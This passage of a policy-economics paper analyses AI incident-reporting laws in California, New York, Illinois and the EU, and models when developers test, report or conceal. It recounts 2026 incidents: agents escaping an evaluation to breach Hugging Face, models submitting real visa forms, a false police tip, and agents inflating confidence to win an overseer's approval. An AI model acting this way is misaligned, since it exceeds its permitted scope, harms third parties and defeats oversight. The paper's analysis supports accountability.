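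The larger worry was how other companies would react. Creighton (1996) lists four states, including Colorado, that passed laws protecting companies' environmental audits between July 1993 and May 1994. In a 1995 survey that Volokh cites, nearly two-thirds of companies with audit programmes said they would expand them if there were no penalties for problems they found, reported and corrected. Among companies without audits, only 20% said they feared the information could be used against them. Companies had reason to overstate this fear, since many of them wanted the laws that their answers supported. *Moving Beyond the Body Count and Toward Compliance* also cites an advocate who said that surveys of state attorneys general had found only one case where audit information was used in enforcement. But a company decides whether to test based on the *p* it expects, even if its lawyers exaggerate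 it.

### When a risk assessment triggers the duty

An AI law can create the same incentive if the duty to report depends on a risk assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if the law sets no minimum requirements for the assessment, a company gains by skipping it or doing it less rigorously. A developer could give its model fewer attempts or worse tools for a hacking task, then truthfully report that the model failed.

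Tests can also cause incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If developers must report what goes wrong during tests, the expected cost of those reports adds to *c* and discourages dangerous tests. But exempting test incidents would leave the regulator uninformed about events like the Hugging Face breach.

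### Minimum tests

Polinsky and Shavell observe that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate information gathering, since disclosure could then no longer discourage testing. But real testing rules have gaps. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke. An AI rule that names certain tests would similarly miss dangers nobody had thought of when it was written.

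Effort is harder to regulate than the choice of test. Suppose the law requires a log search, and the developer can comply in two ways. A thorough search costs $1 million and finds every incident, while a keyword search costs $200,000 and finds one in ten. At *r* = $20 million, the thorough search has a net cost of $500,000 after repairs and the keyword search has a net cost of $150,000. The developer therefore runs the keyword search, which satisfies the law. It would choose the thorough search only if *r* were no more than about $16 million.

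Developers may also prefer tests that are easy to pass. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who choose their own test and can hide the result by claiming it was inconclusive. Among simple pass/fail tests, the sellers choose ones that are too easy, and a regulator can better inform the market by raising the standard. A higher standard helps when outsiders can see what a pass means, but it does not show them whether the tester was trying to find anything.

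David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026). A regulator could have outsiders repeat a random sample of developers' tests in this way and penalise developers whose own tests missed what a competent search would find.

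### Reports on a fixed schedule

If reports are due every quarter, a developer cannot avoid the duty by skipping an assessment. Arnold and Llerena also credit METR with arguing that periodic reports remove the incentive to rush assessments before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores for internally used models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

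Separating the report from the launch resembles a rule proposed by Bar-Gill and Porat, under which a seller discloses only after the contract is concluded. Sellers then have more reason to investigate than if they had to disclose beforehand, because what they find cannot prevent the sale. For AI, the drawback is that a dangerous system may be in use for up to 90 days before the regulator learns of the finding. Urgent incidents would still need a separate, faster reporting duty.

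A schedule also doesn't change the search condition, because a developer that has looked nowhere can truthfully report every quarter that it found nothing. California already requires quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues note that the law does not specify what information to disclose about that use. The form could require developers to state which logs they searched, how many test runs they made and how many hours their staff spent. These are past facts that an auditor can check, so a developer that had barely looked would have to admit it or tell a provable lie. Even then, a developer could spend many hours on a poor search.

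### Protection for what developers find

Colorado's audit law made voluntary self-evaluations privileged and gave limited immunity from penalties. The Colorado Attorney General (1998) argued that the state could still obtain legally required records. An AI law could likewise protect a developer's analysis of its logs but not the logs themselves. Volokh, who supports audit privilege, reports a federal official's objection that enforcement often depends on tips and confidential sources. If employees cannot testify about an audit, the regulator loses one way of catching a developer that hides its findings.

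Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate reports. The drawback, as with aviation's confidential reports, is that the regulator could not use them to act against a particular developer.

Unlike required tests, lower fines for self-discovered incidents reward effort, because a developer gets the discount only if it finds something. But they work badly for rare faults. If π is 1% instead of 10%, c/π rises to $100 million, and the regulator would have to pay the developer $75 million for each incident it found. The regulator could instead keep the $20 million fine and contribute $950,000 towards the cost of each search, but the developer could then take the money and run only the keyword search.

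## What AI incident laws require and how developers have reported

The worked examples so far mostly used a $100 million sanction for hiding an incident, but American AI laws set much smaller ones. California, New York and Illinois each require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", and each caps the fine for a first failure to report at $1 million. The European Union can fine the largest companies more than a thousand times as much, but it defines a reportable incident differently.

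California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois modeled their laws on its text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced a version passed in 2025. Its reporting duty, set out in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), begins on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026, and its reporting duty also starts in January 2027, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. California's law was therefore the only one of the three in force during the incidents of 2026.

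The EU column below covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act requires their providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines in days come from the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
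| Clock starts | On discovery | On a determination, or on learning facts that support a reasonable belief | On learning facts that support a reasonable belief | When the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
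| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Authorities must protect trade secrets |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, the 24-hour notice goes to whichever police or public safety agency suits the emergency. Under the EU's Code, companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A company that hasn't signed the Code must still report under the Act, but it has no fixed number of days in which to do so. This duty has applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine providers for breaking it until August 2026.

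### Which incidents count

Arnold and Llerena point out that the three states define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require that someone has already been harmed. The first covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if this results in death or injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The third is loss of control that causes death or injury. Under these categories, a developer whose most dangerous model has been stolen therefore has no duty to report the theft until someone is hurt.

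The fourth category, mentioned earlier, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no harm results. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". If any of these three conditions isn't met, a developer has an honest reason not to report.

Arnold and Llerena applied the conditions one at a time to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen information, which may count as deceiving OpenAI. But they may just have used every available means of solving the task, and it was unclear from public accounts whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The breach happened during an evaluation, but the exemption for evaluations arguably did not apply because the evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill,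 not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to meet, since the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

An incident is reportable only if all three conditions hold. Suppose a developer's lawyer gives each condition a 70% chance of holding and treats them as independent. The chance that all three hold is then 0.7³, or about 34%, so the lawyer can advise in good faith that the incident is probably not reportable.

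California's authorities also said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the narrow coverage a mistake. The governor had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

A developer can also influence the answer in advance by describing its evaluations broadly. If it says they test whether agents will evade any kind of control, it can argue that almost any evasion during them was behaviour the evaluation was designed to elicit. The fourth category is also limited to deception "against the frontier developer", so it excludes incidents in which an agent deceives the police or a customer but hides nothing from the company that built it.

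Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report any deception or loss of control, without further conditions, as well as events that reveal unexpected capabilities or security failures. They object to the present rule mainly because a developer must often investigate before it can tell whether an event was deceptive or dangerous, although the purpose of a report is to start that investigation. Wider requirements would bring in more trivial reports, but they argue that the states can handle them because each report is so short. However, the developer would still decide whether its own model's capability was "unexpected". A list of observable events, such as any unauthorised connection by an agent to an outside system, would leave less to the developer's judgement.

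### When the clock starts

Suppose an agent evades its monitoring on March 1. An engineer sees the relevant logs on March 10. The safety team finishes its analysis on April 10, and on April 20 the company's lawyers decide that the event was a critical safety incident.

| Law | Deadline if seeing the logs starts the clock | Latest deadline the developer could argue for |
|---|---|---|
| California | March 25 | May 5 |
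| New York | March 13 | April 23 |
| Illinois | March 13 | April 13 |

California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident". The engineer discovered an event on March 10, but the company could say that it discovered a *critical safety incident* only when its lawyers had applied the definition. New York's law has a similar difficulty because it starts the clock at a determination "or" a reasonable belief, without specifying that the earlier one governs. A court might well decide that it does, since otherwise the reference to a reasonable belief would have little effect. Illinois uses only the reasonable belief. To justify a later start there, a developer has to argue that the logs alone did not support a reasonable belief and that its analysis did, which is harder if the engineer's messages from March 10 show alarm.

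None of these clocks starts until somebody at the company has looked at the logs.

### What a report has to contain

California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model, and New York's form requires the same. A developer could complete either form truthfully in half a page. Arnold and Llerena list what such a report on the Hugging Face breach could omit, including how well OpenAI had secured the test environment, how long the company took to notice the breach, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it.

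In all three states, a developer that later learns more "may" file an amended report. In the earlier example of the agent that read forty customers' files, suppose the developer knew of only one affected customer when it reported and learned of the other thirty-nine a week later. These sections would not require it to correct the report, so it could understate the incident without making a statement it knew to be false. Signatories to the EU's Code promise updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution, so leaving the report uncorrected would breach the Code.

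The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, including those in engineers' early estimates. It also means that the regulator must show that the developer knew a statement was false or was unreasonable to believe it, and half a page of text is unlikely to reveal either.

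### The fines compared with the cost of reporting

The earlier condition for reporting was that the sanction after a self-report be no higher than the expected sanction for hiding the incident (r ≤ ps). An incident does not in itself violate the three state laws, so a developer that reports on time may owe nothing. In that case r = 0, which satisfies the condition for any *p* above zero.

That changes if the incident shows that the developer broke its own published safety framework, which is a separate violation. Reporting then exposes it to a fine of up to $1 million. In California, hiding the incident exposes it to up to $2 million, for breaking the framework and for failing to report. If the state imposed the maximum each time, reporting would be cheaper only when p was at least 50%. In New York or Illinois, where the failure to report might count as a second violation with a $3 million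 cap, the threshold would be 25%. The laws scale fines to severity, so an attorney general could seek a smaller fine from a developer that reported, but none of the three laws guarantees one.

The larger costs come from outside the fine. Let *K* now include all of these, such as lost sales or a delayed launch, as well as the cost of a pause. With r = 0, the earlier condition for a report that costs *K* becomes

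K ≤ ps / (1 − p).

The table gives the largest *K*, in millions of dollars, at which a developer still reports. The middle column can represent either a later violation in New York or Illinois, or one incident hidden from all three states. The last column uses the EU maximum of $1.41 billion for a company with annual revenue of $47 billion.

| Chance of getting caught | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $3 million | Fine of $1.41 billion |
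|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 157 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 353 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 1,410 |
| 90% | 9 | 27 | 12,690 |

The same company takes in about $1.8 billion every two weeks. If news of an incident cost it 1% of that, K would be $18 million. A $1 million fine would make reporting worthwhile only if the company thought its chance of getting caught was at least about 95%. For a $3 million fine, the threshold would be about 86%. For the EU maximum, it would be 1.3%, although the Commission would have to prove that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and might impose a much smaller fine.

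The developer has to estimate *p*, the chance that the authorities both learn of the event and prove that it was reportable. Even a widely publicized breach may have a low *p* if it probably falls outside the definition. With the lawyer's 34%, the expected fine is at most $340,000 even when everyone already knows what happened.

There is a reasonable case for low fines if reporting costs little. The three reporting sections do not require a pause after a report, and they exempt reports from public-records requests. If the only cost were $150,000 of staff and lawyers' time, a $1 million fine would be enough at any *p* above 15%. The law can therefore work when an incident affects no customers and the developer expects it to stay confidential. It does much less to deter silence when a report could delay a launch.

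Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less must also report critical safety incidents if they have trained a frontier model, but the penalty sections of all three laws, including the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), apply only to large frontier developers. Under these laws *s* is zero for a smaller company, so any disadvantage of reporting gives it a reason not to report.

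### Lawsuits, reputation and other regulators

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that the details in a candid report that help prevent the next incident, such as what engineers knew at the time, could be equally valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. An exemption from public-records requests keeps a report from journalists and rivals, but it is not a privilege that keeps the report out of court. The state laws also lack protections like those in aviation, which stop authorities from using a report against the person who filed it. In Illinois, the developer sends its report directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for the fine.

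Liability can also favour reporting if juries punish concealment. Suppose a developer that reports a breach would settle with the victims for $30 million, while one that hid the breach and got caught would pay $150 million. If the chance of getting caught is p = 0.2, the expected costs are equal, and the $1 million fine makes reporting cheaper by $200,000 on average. If the developer expected to pay only $100 million after getting caught, hiding the breach would save it about $10 million on average, even with the fine.

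*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes several older American laws that could add to *s*. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that misrepresent the safety of their products, including by concealing known dangers. All 50 states require companies to tell people about breaches of certain personal data. Prosecutors could use fraud and hacking laws if a company recklessly or knowingly let its system commit a crime. But as of mid-September 2026, no general federal rule required developers to disclose alarming behaviour found in testing if it had led to no data breach, investor loss or consumer harm.

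Public companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. As in New York, the company decides this itself, but the SEC requires it to do so without unreasonable delay. The rule concerns attacks that endanger the company's own systems or data, so it may not cover a developer whose agent breaks into somebody else's. It will matter more to AI developers as they go public, which Anthropic applied to do in October 2026.

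Laws against false statements can also encourage developers to say less. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework and binds it to what it writes. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI commits to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI published no tiers for three releases between June and September. OpenAI told *Fortune* it was "confident" that it complied with the law, and said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

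If the allegation is right and each release counts as one violation, the maximum fine is $3 million. A company with a vaguer framework would not have broken a commitment by doing the same thing. Developers that see this may remove specific commitments when they next update their frameworks, which they must review every year. They would have to publish a justification for any material change, and the embarrassment of doing so may deter some of them.

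### Federal steps in October 2026

The federal government moved towards incident reporting over a few days in October. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting breaches and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer mentions no fine for failing to comply. Without a fine, *s* in the formula is whatever the government can do to a company by other means, such as withholding contracts, and developers have to guess its size.

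The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary federal guidance on training and evaluating advanced AI agents. It introduces a new category, the "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator had set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident, and provides channels for reporting both.

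This definition drops the conditions that let developers stay silent under the state laws. It doesn't require injury or deception, and it doesn't exempt behaviour that an evaluation was meant to elicit. Developers still have some discretion in deciding what is "significant" and whether a broad instruction covered what the agent did. The guidance also excludes cases where an adversary directed the agent, for example through hostile instructions hidden in a web page. This exclusion separates two different failures, but it also lets a developer reclassify an embarrassing incident as an outside attack if the evidence is unclear.

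The state laws may make the federal guidance binding on some developers, even though it is voluntary. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" as a substitute for the state's own reporting rule if the federal reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose this option would break state law if it failed to meet the federal standard. New York has a similar provision and would also ask for a copy of each report. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if that standard also required independent audits. But developers don't have to take the option, and one that wanted to report less would stay with the narrower state definition.

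*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer and published on November 10, examines how California should implement SB 53. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy by trusting companies to disclose risks and giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

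### How four incidents in 2026 became public

OpenAI (2026), in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, says that the attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13 and that it discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Arnold and Llerena give the dates of the public statements. In a separate case, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The other two cases in the table come from Hoefer.

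| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Those affected knew | Public statement | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 16 | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | By July 30 | No date given | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model and US visa forms | May and August | By October | By October | October | Anthropic |
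| Anthropic model and Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | October | Anthropic |

OpenAI said that its agents had acted in unanticipated ways and that researchers had switched off some of its product safeguards for the evaluation. Anthropic attributed the three break-ins to misconfigured evaluations. In the visa case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. In Philadelphia, a model sent the police a false tip about a homicide.

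None of the four incidents clearly met California's definition. The visa applications and the police tip injured nobody, and although the model misled a public authority in both cases, there was no sign that it had deceived Anthropic. After a dispute over the Hugging Face breach, the state decided that it did not meet the definition. These disclosures are poor evidence about how well SB 53 works, because the companies had no clear duty to make them and were under pressure from the victims, the press, the government and perhaps their own staff.

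Three of the cases would count as control incidents under the October guidance if the actions were significant enough, because agents left the environments their operators had set up for them. Whether the police tip also qualifies depends on the model's instructions and limits.

### Late detection and late disclosure

A report can arrive late because the developer noticed the incident late or because it waited after noticing. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took seven to nine days to identify its own agents as the likely attackers, then published within a day. Hugging Face had already announced the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible. A 72-hour deadline counted from OpenAI's identification of its agents would not have made it publish sooner, because it published two days before that deadline would have passed.

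In Philadelphia, Anthropic took roughly two months or more to detect the tip, then between a few days and two weeks to tell the police, who criticised the delay in detecting and reporting it. Most of the delay came before detection, when none of the state reporting deadlines would have started to run. Hoefer gives no detection date for the visa forms, so the gap of up to five months between the first applications and the disclosure could have come before or after detection.

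Heavier fines for silence shorten the wait after detection, while slow detection calls for better monitoring or a lower cost of searching. A regulator that tries to address both by fining any report filed more than, say, eight weeks after the event itself can discourage reporting, because a developer that finds an incident in the tenth week would admit to lateness by reporting it. If the fine for lateness is $5 million and p is 0.2, the developer stays silent unless concealment carries a sanction of at least $25 million.

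The dates of detection in the table also come mostly from the companies. A developer that knew in August and disclosed in October has a reason to say that it found out in late September. Nothing suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI did this, but a public statement cannot rule it out. An investigator would have to check when automatic alerts fired, when an engineer opened them and when managers first discussed them. The October guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did. If developers applied the same standard to records of who saw an alert and when, investigators could prove that a reported date was false.

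### The Cruise report

None of the four AI cases involves a documented false report. In a neighbouring industry, the robotaxi company Cruise, then owned mainly by General Motors, filed one. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

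A standing federal order required companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, first within a day and again after ten days. Cruise's written reports described the collision but left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In September 2024 the agency announced a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. Two months later the Department of Justice announced that Cruise had admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and that it would pay a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement to defer prosecution.

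Cruise's lawyers at Quinn Emanuel had investigated earlier and published their findings in January 2024. They reported that staff had planned to show officials a video of the crash rather than describe it, but connection problems had disrupted the video. They did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators in those meetings, but they blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. The connection problems don't explain why the written reports also omitted the dragging.

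The federal penalties total $2 million, in the same range as the fines in the state AI laws. Cruise's other losses were far larger. On October 24, 2023, three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. It is hard to say how much of these losses resulted from the report and how much from the crash.

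Concealment was also likely to fail. The victim was seriously injured, emergency workers were at the scene, and the car had recorded a video, so *p* was close to one. When *p* is that high, a developer gains by reporting honestly even if *K* is very large. Cruise still filed a false report, which suggests that raising *p* and *s* will not stop every false report. The people who write them may be frightened, badly organised or overconfident about what officials will notice.

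The authorities could prove the falsehood because the duty to report depended on simple facts. A crash of a certain kind had happened, Cruise had to describe it, and the video showed an event that the description left out. If the order had applied only to crashes that demonstrated "materially increased" risk, Cruise could have filed nothing and argued that the collision was the other driver's fault. If it had required only the date and a short statement, with no second report after ten days, Cruise could more easily have defended the omission as an early misunderstanding.

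### Incidents that never surfaced

In all four AI cases from 2026, someone outside the company had evidence of what happened. Hugging Face and the three organisations could examine their own systems, the State Department had 20 strange applications, and the police had a false tip. The list contains no incident confined to a developer's own servers.

Suppose that in one year there are 10 incidents with outside witnesses and 100 without. If 80% of the first group and 2% of the second become public, newspapers will report eight and two. Readers would conclude that four in five incidents have outside witnesses, when the true share is one in eleven, and they would underestimate the total by a factor of eleven. Different percentages could imply a different total for the same ten news stories, and readers can't tell from the stories which percentages are right.

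Comparisons between companies are equally uncertain. Anthropic appears in the table three times and OpenAI once. Anthropic's agents may have misbehaved more often, or Anthropic may have searched harder or been more willing to publish what it found. It disclosed the visa applications alongside several other unintended actions by its models. A developer missing from the table may have had no incidents or may never have looked for them. If customers and officials read the table as a safety ranking, they will reward companies that search less for incidents.

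California's first annual public summary of the critical safety incidents reviewed by its Office of Emergency Services is due on January 1, 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary is due a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. All three will contain anonymised and aggregated figures. A count of zero in California's first summary could mean that developers had no qualifying incidents, failed to find them, found incidents that their lawyers judged to be outside the definition, or broke the law by not reporting them. Random audits like those described earlier would help distinguish these explanations.

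## Warnings given as probabilities

In the early-warning example, a developer put the chance of a serious accident at 20%, reported 2%, and risked little if no accident happened that year. A regulator can make that lie costly without proving the report false by announcing a *scoring rule*, a formula that sets a payment based on the reported probability and the eventual outcome.

The best-known formula is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 in a journal for weather forecasters. Let *f* be the reported probability of an accident and *t* the developer's true belief. The penalty is (1 − f)² if the accident happens and f² if it doesn't. The developer therefore expects a penalty of

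t(1 − f)² + (1 − t)f² = t(1 − t) + (f − t)².

The report does not affect the first term on the right. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when f = t.

Suppose the regulator charges $100 million times the penalty. If the developer believes the risk is 20% but reports 2%, it pays $40,000 instead of $4 million in a year without an accident, and about $96 million instead of $64 million in a year with one. Given its 20% estimate, lying raises its expected payment by $3.24 million.

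Without the square, the penalty would be the distance between the report and the outcome, and the developer's expected penalty would be t + (1 − 2t)f. For any belief below 50%, that is lowest at f = 0, so a developer that believed 20% would report zero. A rule is *strictly proper* if the true belief is always the only best report. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a theorem by Gneiting and Raftery that describes all such rules. Each corresponds to a strictly convex curve over the possible beliefs. A forecaster that believes *t* and reports *f* expects a score equal to the height at *t* of the line that touches the curve at *f*. That line lies below the curve everywhere except at *f*, so the forecaster does best to report *t*.

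The score does not depend on what other developers report, so the rule is strategy-proof for a developer that cares only about its average score. But a regulator asks for warnings to act on them, which gives the developer a reason to care about the regulator's response as well as its score. That response can also change whether the accident happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes McCarthy's 1956 assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event.

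### When a high number triggers a pause

Suppose a report of 20% or more triggers a pause that costs the developer *K*, and the regulator multiplies the Brier penalty by *W* dollars. Assume for now that the pause does not affect whether the accident used for scoring happens.

A developer that believes 30% can report just under 20%. This raises its expected penalty by 0.1² × W = 0.01W and saves it *K*. It tells the truth only if *W* is at least 100K, or $4 billion for the $40 million pause. In general, honesty requires

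W ≥ K / (t − 0.2)².

| Developer's belief | Added penalty for reporting just under 20% | Smallest *W* for honesty | *W* if K = $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.64W | 1.6K | $63 million |
| 50% | 0.09W | 11K | $444 million |
| 30% | 0.01W | 100K | $4 billion |
| 21% | 0.0001W | 10,000K | $400 billion |
| 20.1% | 0.000001W | 1,000,000K | $40 trillion |

For any finite *W*, a developer whose belief exceeds the 20% threshold by less than √(K/W) gains by understating it. A larger *W* narrows this band but can't eliminate it, and neither can any other strictly proper rule with finite penalties. When the true belief is barely above 20%, the line that touches the curve at the honest report and the line that touches it just under 20% have almost the same height at that belief, so lying barely raises the expected penalty.

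*W* is also the largest possible fine, which a developer owes if it reports zero and then has an accident. If the law capped *W* at $1 million, as with the state fines for a first failure to report, even a developer certain of an accident would report just under 20% if a pause would cost it more than $640,000.

The regulator could instead scale its restrictions with the reported probability, so that they cost the developer K × f. The developer then minimises W(f − t)² + Kf, and its best report is t − K/(2W). With W at $200 million and K at $40 million, it subtracts 10 percentage points. A regulator that knew W and K could add the 10 points back, but not for developers with a belief below 10%, who would all report zero. Gradual restrictions also leave a very dangerous system partly in use and burden a fairly safe one.

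Another option is to compensate the developer for the pause. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes rules of this kind that Boutilier devised for experts with a stake in the decision. If the regulator pays exactly *K* whenever it orders a pause, only the score influences the report, and the developer again does best by reporting truthfully. But the regulator has to know *K*. If W is $500 million and the regulator pays $5 million too little, developers with beliefs between 20% and 30% still understate them. If it pays $5 million too much, those with beliefs between 10% and 20% exaggerate them to get a profitable pause.

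### Setting the trigger lower

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study the same conflict in an AI agent that must state its confidence before acting. An overseer approves the action if the stated confidence is high enough. The agent earns a score for accurate confidence and another reward for approval. Lovén and colleagues prove that the agent cannot always choose the most useful action, report its true confidence and get approval if the overseer would reject some of the most useful actions when told the agent's true confidence. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an agent that truthfully reports 60% confidence cannot meet a 70% threshold.

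Their calculation of how much the agent will exaggerate is more useful to a regulator. The agent inflates its confidence to the threshold if the reward for approval exceeds the weight on accuracy times the square of the gap between its true confidence and the threshold. For a developer understating its risk, the condition is K > W(t − 0.2)², as above. An overseer that knows these quantities can allow for the exaggeration by moving the threshold.

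The regulator can pause every system with a risk of 20% or more by setting the trigger at 20% minus √(K/W). If W is 100 times K, the trigger is 10%.

- A developer that believes 15% reports just under 10%. This costs it 0.25K, which is less than the pause.
- A developer that believes 25% would have to pay 2.25K to get under 10%, so it reports 25% and accepts the pause.

The regulator pauses exactly the systems it wanted to pause, and *W* only has to exceed 25K, or $1 billion. By the revelation principle, a version with honest reports also exists. In that version, the regulator pauses at 20% but scores any report between 10% and 20% as if it were 10%. The developer that believes 15% can then report 15% at no extra cost. The score is no longer proper by itself, because it jumps at 20%, and the jump offsets the pause.

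This solution requires *K* to be the same for every developer. Suppose *W* is $4 billion and the regulator has set the trigger at 10% for a pause that costs $40 million. A developer racing to launch would lose $160 million from the pause, so it would hide any risk below 30%. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single threshold that gives the right decisions when the stakes vary.

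They also ran an experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model. They drew up to 32 answers from it for each of 100 tasks and selected the answer with the highest payoff under their formula, which rewarded both accurate confidence and confidence above the threshold. With the strongest reward for passing the threshold, the selected answers had a Brier penalty 41% higher than with no such reward. Results were similar for two other small models. Because the formula chose the answers, the experiment mainly confirms that the formula favours exaggeration, and it is weak evidence about whether a company would lie.

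Their model also scores every report against an observed outcome, but a regulator that pauses a dangerous system may never observe the outcome the developer warned about.

### Warnings that prevent the accident

Suppose a system has a 30% chance of a serious accident this year if it runs and a 1% chance if the regulator pauses it. The regulator asks the developer for the chance of an accident this year and will pause the system if the answer is 20% or more. Every possible answer will be wrong, because the true chance becomes 1% if the answer triggers a pause and stays at 30% if it doesn't. A developer that reports 30% and accepts the pause will probably see no accident, and after several such warnings its record will look alarmist.

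Scoring these answers also gives safer developers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a system has a 15% risk if it runs and, again, 1% if paused. If the developer reports 15%, its expected penalty is 0.1275W. If it reports 20%, the regulator pauses the system and the expected penalty falls to 0.046W, because an accident that almost certainly won't happen is easier to predict. With W = 100K, exaggerating saves the developer about 8K in penalties, while the pause costs it K. The heavy weight meant to stop developers from hiding danger would therefore lead every developer with a risk between about 6% and 20% to exaggerate it to get a pause.

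Oesterheld and colleagues study forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one honest forecast exists, but a proper scoring rule may not reward it.

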